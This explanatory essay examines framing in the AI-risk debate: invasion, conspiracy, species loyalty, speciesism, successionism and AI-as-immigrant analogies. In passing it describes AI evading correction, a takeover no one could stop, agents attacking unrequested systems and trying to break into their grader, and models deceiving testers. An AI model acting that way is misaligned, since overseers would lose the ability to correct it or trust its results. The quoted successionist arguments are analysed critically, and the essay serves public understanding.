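# Race, nation and conspiracy in public rhetoric about AI threats

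## What a frame is and how it brings an old idea into the AI debate

People who argue over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity borrow much of their language from older political quarrels. Some people who fear AI describe it as an invading people or a replacement population, and ask listeners to be loyal to their species. Some who think the fear is misplaced trace it to eugenics, the programme of improving a population by controlling who reproduces, or call it a plot by the companies that sell AI. Politicians speak of AI development as a race that their nation must win. Each of these is a frame, a way of presenting a subject that emphasises some considerations over others. Whether a frame is decent, ugly or misleading does not determine whether the claim it contains is true, so the wording of a warning is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it.

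The warning concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Companies train AI systems largely by rewarding outputs that score well, and a system can learn to score well without learning the goals its makers had in mind. Getting a system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has fully solved it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, as Field reported in *‘Sock puppets’* (2026). AI systems have also begun to help build their successors, which speeds up progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this could outrun people's ability to understand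 and control the results. A system more capable than its supervisors, with different goals, would have reason to evade correction, because correction would keep it from those goals. The feared outcome is what Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human ratings and now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, calls an AI takeover, in which AI systems are in charge and no person, not even a president, could stop them.

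Estimates of the likelihood of an AI takeover differ a great deal. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of one within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he put the risk for the next year alone nearer 10% than 1%, speaking for himself and not for the board. Concern extends well beyond the companies. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he is not worried. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts chaired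 by Bengio, also found that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. All these figures are personal judgements, because there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

### Values and weights

In *Framing Theory* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman use "frame" both for what a speaker says and for what a listener has in mind when judging an issue. A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how a question is presented, with the facts unchanged. In a standard example, people are more willing to let a hate group hold a rally when the question opens with the importance of free speech than when it opens with the risk of violence, although they knew about both beforehand.

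Chong and Druckman set out the usual model of how this happens, in which an attitude is a sum:

Attitude = Σ vᵢ · wᵢ

Here vᵢ is how good or bad the thing looks to a person on consideration i, and wᵢ is how much that consideration counts in the person's judgement. The weights normally add up to 1. Suppose a voter is considering a law to regulate AI. She scores its effect on safety at +4 and its effect on her country's competitiveness at −3. At first she cares mainly about safety. Then she hears a speech that describes AI as a race against a rival nation.

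| Consideration | Value (v) | Weight before | v · w | Weight after the "race" speech | v · w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +4 | 0.7 | +2.8 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Competitiveness | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Attitude to the law | | | **+1.9** | | **−0.2** |

She has gone from support to slight opposition, though she still expects the law to help safety and harm competitiveness exactly as much as before. With these values, she moves from support to opposition when the weight she gives safety falls below 3/7, or about 0.43.

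Evidence changes the other term. If an economist convinced her that the law would barely slow domestic firms, competitiveness might move from −3 to −1, and even with the "race" weights her attitude would be 1.6 − 0.6 = +1.0. A speaker can also add a consideration that the listener had never connected with the subject, and borrowed frames are well suited to this. Suppose someone tells the voter that only disloyal people want AI regulated, and loyalty enters the sum at −5. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.2 for competitiveness and 0.3 for loyalty, the total is 2.0 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.1, so she opposes the law even though safety still has the largest weight.

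The model is a simplification, since people don't actually think in such numbers. A word like "race" probably changes what listeners believe as well as what they pay attention to. Frames tend to have less effect on people who hold firm views or hear a rival frame at the same time, and framing experiments about AI have found both small and larger shifts. The model also doesn't show which weights are correct. Drawing attention to a danger that voters have neglected is framing too, and it may improve their judgement.

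Old ideas are attractive in a new field partly because they save effort. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and compares them with a computer analysis of the topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It found that people used frames to cope with four difficulties: keeping up with the news, talking to people outside their own group, deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society, and trading one aim off against another. A familiar story helps with each of these. If AI is described as an invasion, for example, everyone already knows what that means, who is to blame and what has to come first.

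The same study describes "framing contests", in which people promote rival frames for how developers make AI, what sort of mind it has (if any) and whether to slow down or speed up its development. Language about race and nation bears on the last two, because a speaker who persuades an audience to see AI as a foreign people also strongly suggests how they should respond to it. The data end in 2024, before the warnings of 2026, so the study is a better guide to why people use frames than to which frames now dominate.

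### Taking a borrowed frame apart

Four steps are enough to analyse most borrowed frames:

1. Name the older idea.
2. Say what in the older idea stands for what in AI.
3. State the conclusion that a listener is likely to draw.
4. Find the assumption that the speaker has brought in without arguing for it.

The sentence "AI is an invader" borrows a military idea, in which a foreign force crosses a border to seize another people's country. Politicians have also long called migrants invaders, so a listener may hear either meaning. In the AI version, AI systems are the foreign force, humanity or one nation is the home population, and the territory is jobs, institutions or control over the future. The companies that build AI have no obvious role. A listener can see them as collaborators or as inattentive border guards, and will assign blame accordingly.

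If AI is framed as an invading army, the likely conclusion is that people must drive it out rather than set product standards for it. Citizens under attack accept emergency powers and treat colleagues who want to negotiate as weak or worse. Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified.

The speaker assumes, without arguing for it, that AI comes from outside and arrives hostile. But engineers build AI in ordinary offices, investors fund it, customers buy it, and legislatures can regulate all of them. Amodei stresses this human role in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster and says that the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern the technology. The argument for existential risk doesn't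 require AI to be hostile either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about extinction for many years, writes that a misaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", in a passage that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025).

Part of the comparison holds. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. An engineer whose systems were attacked could reasonably think in terms of defence. But the evidence of danger is the record of what the agents did, and a reader can weigh it without the word "invader". Stated literally, the claim is that AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend,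 and that people may be unable to stop them. That claim can be tested, and it leaves open whether the remedy is a ban, a standard, slower development or better engineering.

### Conspiracy theories and the genetic fallacy

A conspiracy story replaces the invasion story's enemy with a culprit who has a hidden plan. Benjamin Dow, a management professor at Southern Methodist University who studies belief in conspiracy theories, wrote about their spread into the AI debate in a November 2026 article for The Skeptic, *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into ... conspiracy theories*. He defines a conspiracy theory as any account that explains events or conditions by a secret plot in which powerful people pursue harmful aims. He stresses that such theories are not false by definition, since organisations do coordinate in secret, hide damaging information and mislead the public. They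 become a problem when believers accept no explanation except the plot and treat contrary evidence as further proof of it.

Dow's example starts from a reasonable worry about jobs. AI may well displace workers, and AI companies may well conceal things or act in their own interest. The belief that companies are developing AI to abolish jobs and make citizens depend on a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) adds a single coordinated purpose. Evidence of layoffs supports the worry about jobs, but showing a coordinated purpose would take evidence about intentions, such as documents or testimony.

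According to Dow, people adopt these theories partly because the theories meet three psychological needs: to make sense of uncertainty, to feel secure and in control, and to belong. He thinks AI tends to stir up all three. Even the people who build the most advanced systems disagree about what comes next, and a plot replaces that uncertainty with a definite story. It also offers a kind of control, because people can expose or defeat plotters but can't do the same to a diffuse economic process. Those who believe they have seen through the deception also find a sense of belonging with others who share that belief.

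None of this shows whether a particular theory is true, since a belief can be both comforting and correct. Rejecting a belief because it satisfies a need commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Philosophers of science often illustrate this with the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, and the daydream is not evidence for or against it.

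People in the AI debate often judge a claim by its origin. Philip Ball's essay in the magazine Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. Alexander disputes this history because Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Concluding that AI is harmless because the industry spread the idea would be the genetic fallacy. If Alexander is right, the charge that the industry invented the alarm fails, but that would not show that AI is dangerous, since sincere people are often mistaken.

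The source of a claim matters when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. A company's unpublished test results deserve more suspicion if the company profits from them, and the remedy is to let outsiders repeat the tests. The source also matters in deciding who should hold power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is a fair use of motive, because self-regulation would make the public depend on the company's conduct. Karpf can raise the question of motive while agreeing with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely.

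### Frames on both sides

People who dismiss the danger of AI borrow frames as often as people who are alarmed by it. Dow groups the basic-income story with Donald Trump's description of warnings about rogue AI as a "hoax", because both replace argument with claims of a hidden plan. Writers have also compared the AI debate to the Covid-19 pandemic for opposite purposes. Michael Lind's title for a September 2026 essay, *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, likens talk of extinction to public overreaction. Dow recalls the pandemic as a time when conspiracy theories distorted debate and fed resistance to public health measures. A reader who accepts either comparison accepts a judgement about Covid-19 along with one about AI, though evidence about a virus cannot settle what a trained neural network will do.

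Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto-like text from each of three camps: MIRI's statement of the extinction argument, the investor Marc Andreessen's case for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harms to marginalised communities. In their reading, MIRI describes a machine that will be able to destroy humanity and needs an "off switch". Andreessen dismisses cautious critics as "Luddites" or "communists", which links a view about AI to weavers who broke machines or to the losing side of the Cold War. Because the comparison uses only one text per camp, it cannot show how common such language is. Oldenburg and Papyshev also use loaded language themselves. They write that people worried about extinction warn of an "apocalypse", a word from religious prophecy that can lead readers to picture a preacher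 when the person may be a computer scientist with test results.

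## Loyalty to the human species and the charge that it is prejudice

One of the oldest frames in the AI debate treats humanity as a people whom its members can serve or betray. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the pen name Cellarius. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before, and Butler's letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied its idea to machinery. Butler traced "mechanical life" from the lever and the wedge to his own day and concluded that machines would succeed humans as master of the earth, because people were improving them so quickly.

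Butler expected machines to keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. People would be useful, looked after and perhaps better off than before, but no longer in charge. *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, from Pessimists Archive, reproduces the passage in which he still called for "war to the death" and wanted every machine "destroyed by the well-wisher of his species". The harm he predicted was mainly a loss of rank, so his demand rests on loyalty to the human species. A stronger objection to machine rule is that a dependent creature is safe only while its owner wants it, as happened to working horses, whose numbers fell steeply once engines could do their jobs.

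Butler may not have meant the letter seriously. A writer at Integral World, a philosophy website, sees "some irony" in it. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* notes that it later became a chapter of *Erewhon* (1872), Butler's satirical novel. But the idea that a good human sides with humans against machines has persisted, and people now argue over whether it is a virtue or a prejudice.

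### A word modelled on racism

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet he circulated in Oxford against experiments on animals. He too started from Darwin, arguing that if humans differ from other animals only by degree, people need a reason to draw an almost total moral line between them. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In Singer's account, a racist gives more weight to the interests of his own race when they clash with those of another, and a speciesist does the same for his species. Singer argued that both let group membership decide a question that should depend on the interests at stake, and that if a dog and a child feel equal pain, the pain counts equally.

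Singer's principle requires equal weight for equal interests, so it allows different treatment of beings whose interests differ. A dog has no interest in voting, and a person with plans for the next decade loses something by dying that a creature without plans does not. The principle also permits self-defence. A hiker who shoots a charging bear isn't speciesist if she would also shoot a man running at her with an axe.

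Singer has since extended the idea to machines. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking the influence of utilitarian ethics at AI companies, quotes him as saying that a sentient AI would need a moral status "at least like that of animals". This claim applies only to sentient AI, and nobody has yet shown that any AI system can feel anything.

### Larry Page and Elon Musk

The charge of speciesism became famous in the AI debate through an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, co-founder of Google. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce the dangers of powerful technology, describes the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). He dates it to 18 July 2015, at a party in California's Napa Valley that Musk gave with his then wife, where Tegmark was a guest. Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution"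 and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of stopping or enslaving them. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they are made of silicon and not carbon.

The New York Times reporters Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, also place the quarrel in July 2015. They interviewed more than 80 people for this history of the AI industry, including two who attended the party. In their version, Page expected that humans would merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that "the best would win". The biographer Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, puts the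 argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013 and gives Musk's much-quoted answer, "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

If Musk's quarrel with Larry Page took place in 2013, it came before Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind and would help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. If it took place in 2015, it came after the sale and a few months before Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI. Tegmark's exact date and the New York Times interviews make 2015 more likely for the scene by the pool. But Musk and Page had argued about AI for years, and Isaacson may have described an earlier argument or merged several.

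Musk gave the 2015 date in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding nonprofit mission. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the court, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). The story suited his case because it presented him as the founder who had wanted to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes".

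The accounts also disagree about how extreme Page's view was. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said it would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Tegmark reports nothing so extreme. Someone who predicts that AI will turn out well may be as horrified as anyone if it turns out badly, whereas accepting extinction is a value judgement. None of these accounts includes Page's own version of the evening, so it remains uncertain whether he was predicting a good outcome or accepting extinction.

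### The successionists and "team humanity"

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. A prominent advocate is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In one talk he asked his audience to imagine that AIs had taken over and killed everyone, and then asked, "is it so bad?" He thought it "kind of arrogant" to expect the human form to last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI quote the passage in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers, Sutton has also said that "we should not resist succession".

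Sutton was more guarded with David A. Price, whose 2025 essay in the Wall Street Journal called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore summarises the interview in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sutton said that if humans were really "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. He gave no evidence that humans are holding it back. He also asked whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who misbehaves. But children grow up slowly, among adults who are about as strong as the children will ever become, so parents have little need of such a button. The comparison is weakest for an AI that could overpower everyone who made it.

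Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes a gathering of successionists, an invitation-only symposium on building a "worthy successor" to humanity that the entrepreneur Dan Faggella held in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attendance doesn't show agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool. Some guests were transhumanists, who think people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits and hope to keep humanity going in an altered form. A researcher from a large AI company went further, arguing that the human spirit would survive in AIs even if no humans did, because the AIs have learned from human writing.

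Samuel also discusses effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Allegiance is what a citizen owes a country, so Verdon accepts the picture of humanity as a nation but claims no particular loyalty to it.

The number of successionists is unknown. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told Price that there are few of them but they hold influential positions. AI Frontiers cites the impressions of one researcher, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AI will be morally better. Samuel considers the view influential and no longer fringe, but an event whose guests were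 chosen for their interest in successors can't show how common the view is elsewhere.

An AI Frontiers essay answers the successionists in the language of treason. It warns of the "subversive influence" of utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. It calls their influence on AI "a severe insider threat" and doubts that, if forced to choose, they would "help team humanity". In security work, an insider threat is someone who abuses trusted access, such as a spy on the staff. The comparison casts humanity as the country, AI as the foreign power, and an employee with unusual ethical views as the suspected agent. A purge is the likely conclusion of this framing, and the essay does propose that the US government block such people's influence once AI can do more of the research itself. Its title also resembles "suicidal empathy", a phrase that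 Musk and others have used against liberal immigration policy, although the essay doesn't discuss immigration.

The evidence for disloyalty is thin, consisting largely of friendships, marriages and a shared house among people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The essay concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. Its argument about conduct is stronger. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs, an employee who thought this a moral disaster might release a system that could take control. A company can guard against that by requiring several people to approve any release. The rule would also stop an employee who acted for money, and it wouldn't require investigating anyone's philosophy.

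Some successionists speak of their opponents in much the same way. Lanier describes a feeling among AI researchers that people who favour humans over AI carry a "reprehensible mind virus". Accusing opponents of treason or infection treats a moral disagreement as a security or medical problem, and gives no reason to think that either humans or AIs would make better use of the future.

### Is it speciesist to prefer human survival?

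Some effective altruists have turned the charge of speciesism against their own colleagues. Their target is a popular case for delay: an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly everything of value in the future, so lowering the risk even slightly is worth a long wait for AI's benefits. The critics reason as follows:

1. The case for delay requires an AI takeover to destroy nearly all future value.
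2. An asteroid that killed all complex life would do so, because no civilisation could follow.
3. A takeover might not, because the AIs could continue civilisation and might have lives as valuable as human ones.
4. An impartial person doesn't discount a being's interests because of its species or the material of its mind.
5. So anyone who treats a takeover like the asteroid, without evidence that AI lives would be worth less, favours the human species as such.

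The critics accept that killing everyone now alive would be terrible for the victims, and that delay would make sense if AIs lacked consciousness or would cause vast suffering. But they object that advocates of delay rarely argue for either possibility. They suggest replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the case for delay to show how partial it sounds.

A little algebra shows what the dispute turns on. Let H be the value of a future that humans control, A the value of one that AIs control, and Δp the amount by which delay lowers the chance of a takeover. Then:

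Benefit of delay = Δp × (H − A)

Suppose H is 1,000,000 units, and delay lowers the risk by one percentage point but loses 500 units through late cures and other missed benefits.

| Value of an AI-controlled future (A) | Benefit of delay | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (like the asteroid) | 10,000 | +9,500 |
| 900,000 | 1,000 | +500 |
| 950,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 (as good as the human future) | 0 | −500 |

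The critics are right that the usual case for delay assigns almost no value to an AI-controlled future, and that this assumption needs an argument. But delay can be worthwhile even if an AI-controlled future would be worth a large fraction of a human one, because the future at stake is so large. In this example, a critic must show that an AI-controlled future would be at least 95% as good as a human one to defeat the case for delay.

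In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a low A without relying on a preference for humans. They say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values unlike their own. They doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious, and they argue that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, because most possible goals have nothing to do with anyone's flourishing. An AI with such a goal would take the resources that other civilisations, human or alien, might have used. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone and then fills galaxies with complex, endlessly varied puppet shows that no one watches and that have no value.

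If this forecast is right, a person with no special attachment to humans should still oppose a takeover. The critics reply that nobody knows what an AI civilisation would be like, so it might also be far better than ours. But a takeover by force would be evidence about the AIs' values, because a system that killed or overpowered billions of people to get its way would have shown how it treats other minds. Waiting also keeps more options open, since humans can still hand over the future later but can't reverse their own extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once people understand it much better.

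In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander asks what would make a successor to humanity acceptable. He could accept a future in which conscious robots with their own art, philosophy and political squabbles settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. He contrasts this with a future in which an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. His conditions include consciousness, separate individuals, and some interest in art, science and philosophy. He doubts that AIs will meet them by default. He argues that making a successor people could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making an AI they could trust with humanity's fate, so successionists have their own reasons to want alignment research.

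Alexander adds a condition about rights, which no total of wellbeing can capture. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, individual and more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Page would support "Team Human" against them. His reason for siding with humans is that the aliens would violate rights to life, liberty and property. A person can resist murder without claiming that her life is worth more than the murderer's. Strict utilitarians can reject this reply because they give rights no weight apart from their effect on wellbeing. For anyone who believes in rights, however, it answers the charge of speciesism even if A is larger than H.

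A third response, made in an AI Frontiers essay, is to defend partiality towards humans. The essay argues against the claims of a "utility monster", a being so good at turning resources into pleasure that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds could be like this, and have discussed a compromise in which such minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The essay likens the human share to a terrarium, but 0.01% of the resources within reach of a spacefaring civilisation would be vastly more than humanity uses now. It is harder to know whether the AIs would keep to the agreement.

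The essay proposes replacing utilitarianism with "Eigenism", the view that people should give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. Most parents already live this way. But the same rule could excuse a nationalist who cares little for foreigners, or a racist who feels connected only to his own race. The rule needs a limit, and the rights Alexander describes are a plausible one. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but he may not rob another child to pay for it. With that limit, people may prefer a human future and refuse to be replaced, but they would still owe AIs decent treatment if AIs turn out to have interests.

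The critics also make an argument that has little to do with species. Advanced AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill many people now alive, so those people lose out if it is delayed. Whether they should accept the risk depends on how likely the AI is to kill them first, and the critics agree that delay would be rational if the danger were high. Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent is for an AI takeover, which some people might survive, but it is still far above the level at which hope for a cure would clearly justify haste.

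### Fear of those who are different

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that fear of AI is at bottom a fear of difference. He accuses people who worry about AI risk of othering, which means treating a group as alien and threatening because it is not one's own. "Hate" and "intolerance", he has written, "aren't overly strong terms for this attitude". He also thinks that the best single explanation for disagreement about AI is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, quotes these remarks and rebuilds the charge in steps:

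1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs far more than future humans. They expect AIs to be likelier to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property, and to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
2. Neither expectation is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which Hanson defends with claims about both AIs and future humans. He expects AIs to be more like us than the worriers think, because companies will design them to fill jobs and social roles that humans made for humans, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. He expects future humans to be less like us, and our distant descendants may seem as foreign to us as any machine. Values have changed greatly since ancient Greece, and in his view competition, accident and economic change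 altered them more than reasoning did.

Carlsmith thinks the prediction about AIs needs more argument. Training an AI to fit into the economy may not give it human values, just as an employee can excel at his job and care nothing for the firm. Laws against murder and theft work because someone can enforce them, and they may stop working if AIs hold most of the physical power.

Carlsmith grants Hanson more about how human values change. He imagines explaining to Aristotle why slavery is wrong. If Aristotle came to agree, he would be glad that later generations hadn't kept his values, and the change would count as progress by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning drove most of the change. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after hearing all our reasons, and we might be horrified by our descendants in the same way. That would be a reason to take more care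 over the future, not to relax about AI.

Carlsmith doesn't think this settles Hanson's worry. Trying to decide what later beings will value is uncomfortably like tyranny. A couple who choose which child to have aren't brainwashing the child they didn't have, but AI companies repeatedly adjust an existing system, which Carlsmith concedes raises more serious concerns about brainwashing. If AIs have interests, some alignment methods may wrong them, even when the people using those methods are right to be afraid.

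Carlsmith thinks it is sometimes reasonable to fear those who differ from you, depending on whether the difference is dangerous. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, for example, you may reasonably fear his gaining power. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post objected that a line between "us" and "them" misdescribes the worry about AI. The people Hanson criticises fear that possible AI minds vary far more widely than human ones, so a mind that people create without understanding it could want almost anything.

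Carlsmith gives his own shortest case for concern in an earlier essay of the same series. Artificial general intelligences, meaning AIs that can do any intellectual work at least as well as people, would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," he adds. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic", and it does leave out a step, since a more powerful neighbour with friendly aims might be welcome. A fuller version needs three premises:

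1. People build AIs that exceed humans in most abilities, including the ability to gain and use power.
2. Some of these AIs have aims that conflict with human survival or control.
3. Humans then can't correct or stop them.

Tegmark gives two examples that help with the missing step. Humans control tigers, which are stronger than they are, by being smarter. An engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric dam has nothing against the ants who live there. The second example answers part of Hanson's charge, because a person can fear the dam without accusing the engineer of malice.

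The word "species" is misleading in other ways. People choose whether and how to build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. Both "species" and "invader" obscure that choice. "Species" also suggests that AIs must want what evolved animals want, such as territory and offspring, when their aims depend on how people train them.

Carlsmith also warns against the opposite mistake of expecting other creatures to return our goodwill. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to put an electric fence round his camp. In 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleared the site said that Treadwell had behaved as if he were among "people wearing bear costumes". Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to expect them to feel the same about him. This mistake is easier to make with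 AIs, because developers train them on human language and teach them human manners, so an AI's friendliness in conversation is weak evidence that it has good aims.

### Where the comparison with racism holds

The charge of prejudice gets its force from racism, and the two cases share some features and not others.

| Feature | In racism | In fear of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own kind | Always | Yes, if the person would prefer humans whatever the AIs were like |
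| Treating the whole group as alike | Usually | Often, in stories where "the AIs" act as one |
| A real difference in power | None that comes from race | Likely, since companies are trying to build AIs that outperform people |
| A real difference in aims | None that comes from race | An open factual question, which may have a different answer for each system |

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tests the comparison with racism by asking whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He answers that this would be a very strange use of the word. The Native Americans had good reason to fear the colonists because of what the colonists did. The example also shows that the weaker party in a conflict can talk about "us" and "them" without being bigoted, though it doesn't show that AIs will behave like colonists.

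Hanson has most reason to be suspicious when people treat a whole group as alike. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that AIs may have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. An AI that plotted a takeover would have to recruit others, any of which might expose it. This is a good objection to stories in which all AIs act as one, but disunity among AIs offers humans limited protection. The European powers in the Americas fought one another for centuries and still took the land from the people who lived there.

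Generalising is sometimes sound for AIs in a way that it never is for races. Copies of the same model have the same internal settings, so if one deceives its testers under certain conditions, the others probably will too. Members of a race have nothing comparable in common. The inference is weaker between different models, and a company that trains its system well deserves to be judged on its own record.

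Singer's hiker example suggests a way to check for prejudice in any particular case, which is to imagine a group of humans with the same abilities, record of conduct and freedom from outside control as the AIs. If someone would want to restrain those humans just as firmly, they are responding to danger, and the charge of speciesism fails. Trusting the humans but not the AIs on identical evidence does show bias, though humans' shared needs, emotions and long history of living together are also some evidence for trusting them.

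Even with a good reason to restrain an AI, people would still need to decide how they should treat it. Carlsmith points out that enemy soldiers have fears and anxious mothers, but that this is no reason to let them win. Most countries lock up dangerous people but forbid guards to torture them. If some AIs turn out to have feelings, people could be right to control them but still seriously wrong them by causing more suffering than safety requires.

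## AI as immigrant, replacement and racial underclass

While talk of loyalty to humanity places AI outside human society, other speakers compare AI to groups within it, usually ones that many people fear or despise: foreigners who come for jobs, a population accused of replacing another, or servants who may rebel. These comparisons can make an abstract risk easy to understand, but they also repeat old claims about real people.

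### AI as an immigrant

On 20 January 2026 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari told political and business leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis. The immigrants would be millions of AIs that could write love poems and lie better than humans, and could "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He granted that they would also bring benefits by serving as doctors, teachers and border guards that stop human migrants from entering illegally.

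Harari then applied three common complaints about human immigrants to AI. He said AIs would take many jobs, would "completely change the culture of every country", including its religion and romances, and would probably be loyal to a company or government across the ocean, most likely in China or the United States. He added that Washington encourages other countries to close their borders to human immigrants but open them very wide to American AI.

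Harari compares AI systems to migrants, the country that uses them to the host, and American and Chinese companies and governments to the foreign power that the migrants really serve. A listener is likely to conclude that the country needs border controls, with a right to refuse entry and to deport. Harari assumes without argument that newcomers who take jobs, change customs or keep ties abroad are a threat.

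Harari qualified the comparison. He said of the complaints about jobs, culture and loyalty, "I'm not sure that's true of all human immigrants", but he thought they would definitely be true of the AI ones. The qualification is weak because it leaves room for the complaints to be true of most immigrants. Suspicion of disloyalty has done particular harm. In 1942 the US government began to imprison about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, on the theory that they might side with Japan. Harari could have made his point about foreign control by saying that countries are letting foreign companies run parts of their schools and hospitals.

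The point about control is a good one. A hospital that relies on a foreign company's model may get different answers after an update that nobody in the country chose, and it may lose the service if the company or its government withdraws it. But control is also where AI is least like an immigrant. A company can alter every copy of a model that it runs. A nurse who moves from Manila to Oslo makes her own decisions, and nobody in the Philippines can change her opinions overnight. She also pays Norwegian taxes and may one day vote in Norway. The remedies for dependence on foreign AI are also unlike border control. A country can run models on its own computers, keep a second supplier or write guarantees of service into contracts.

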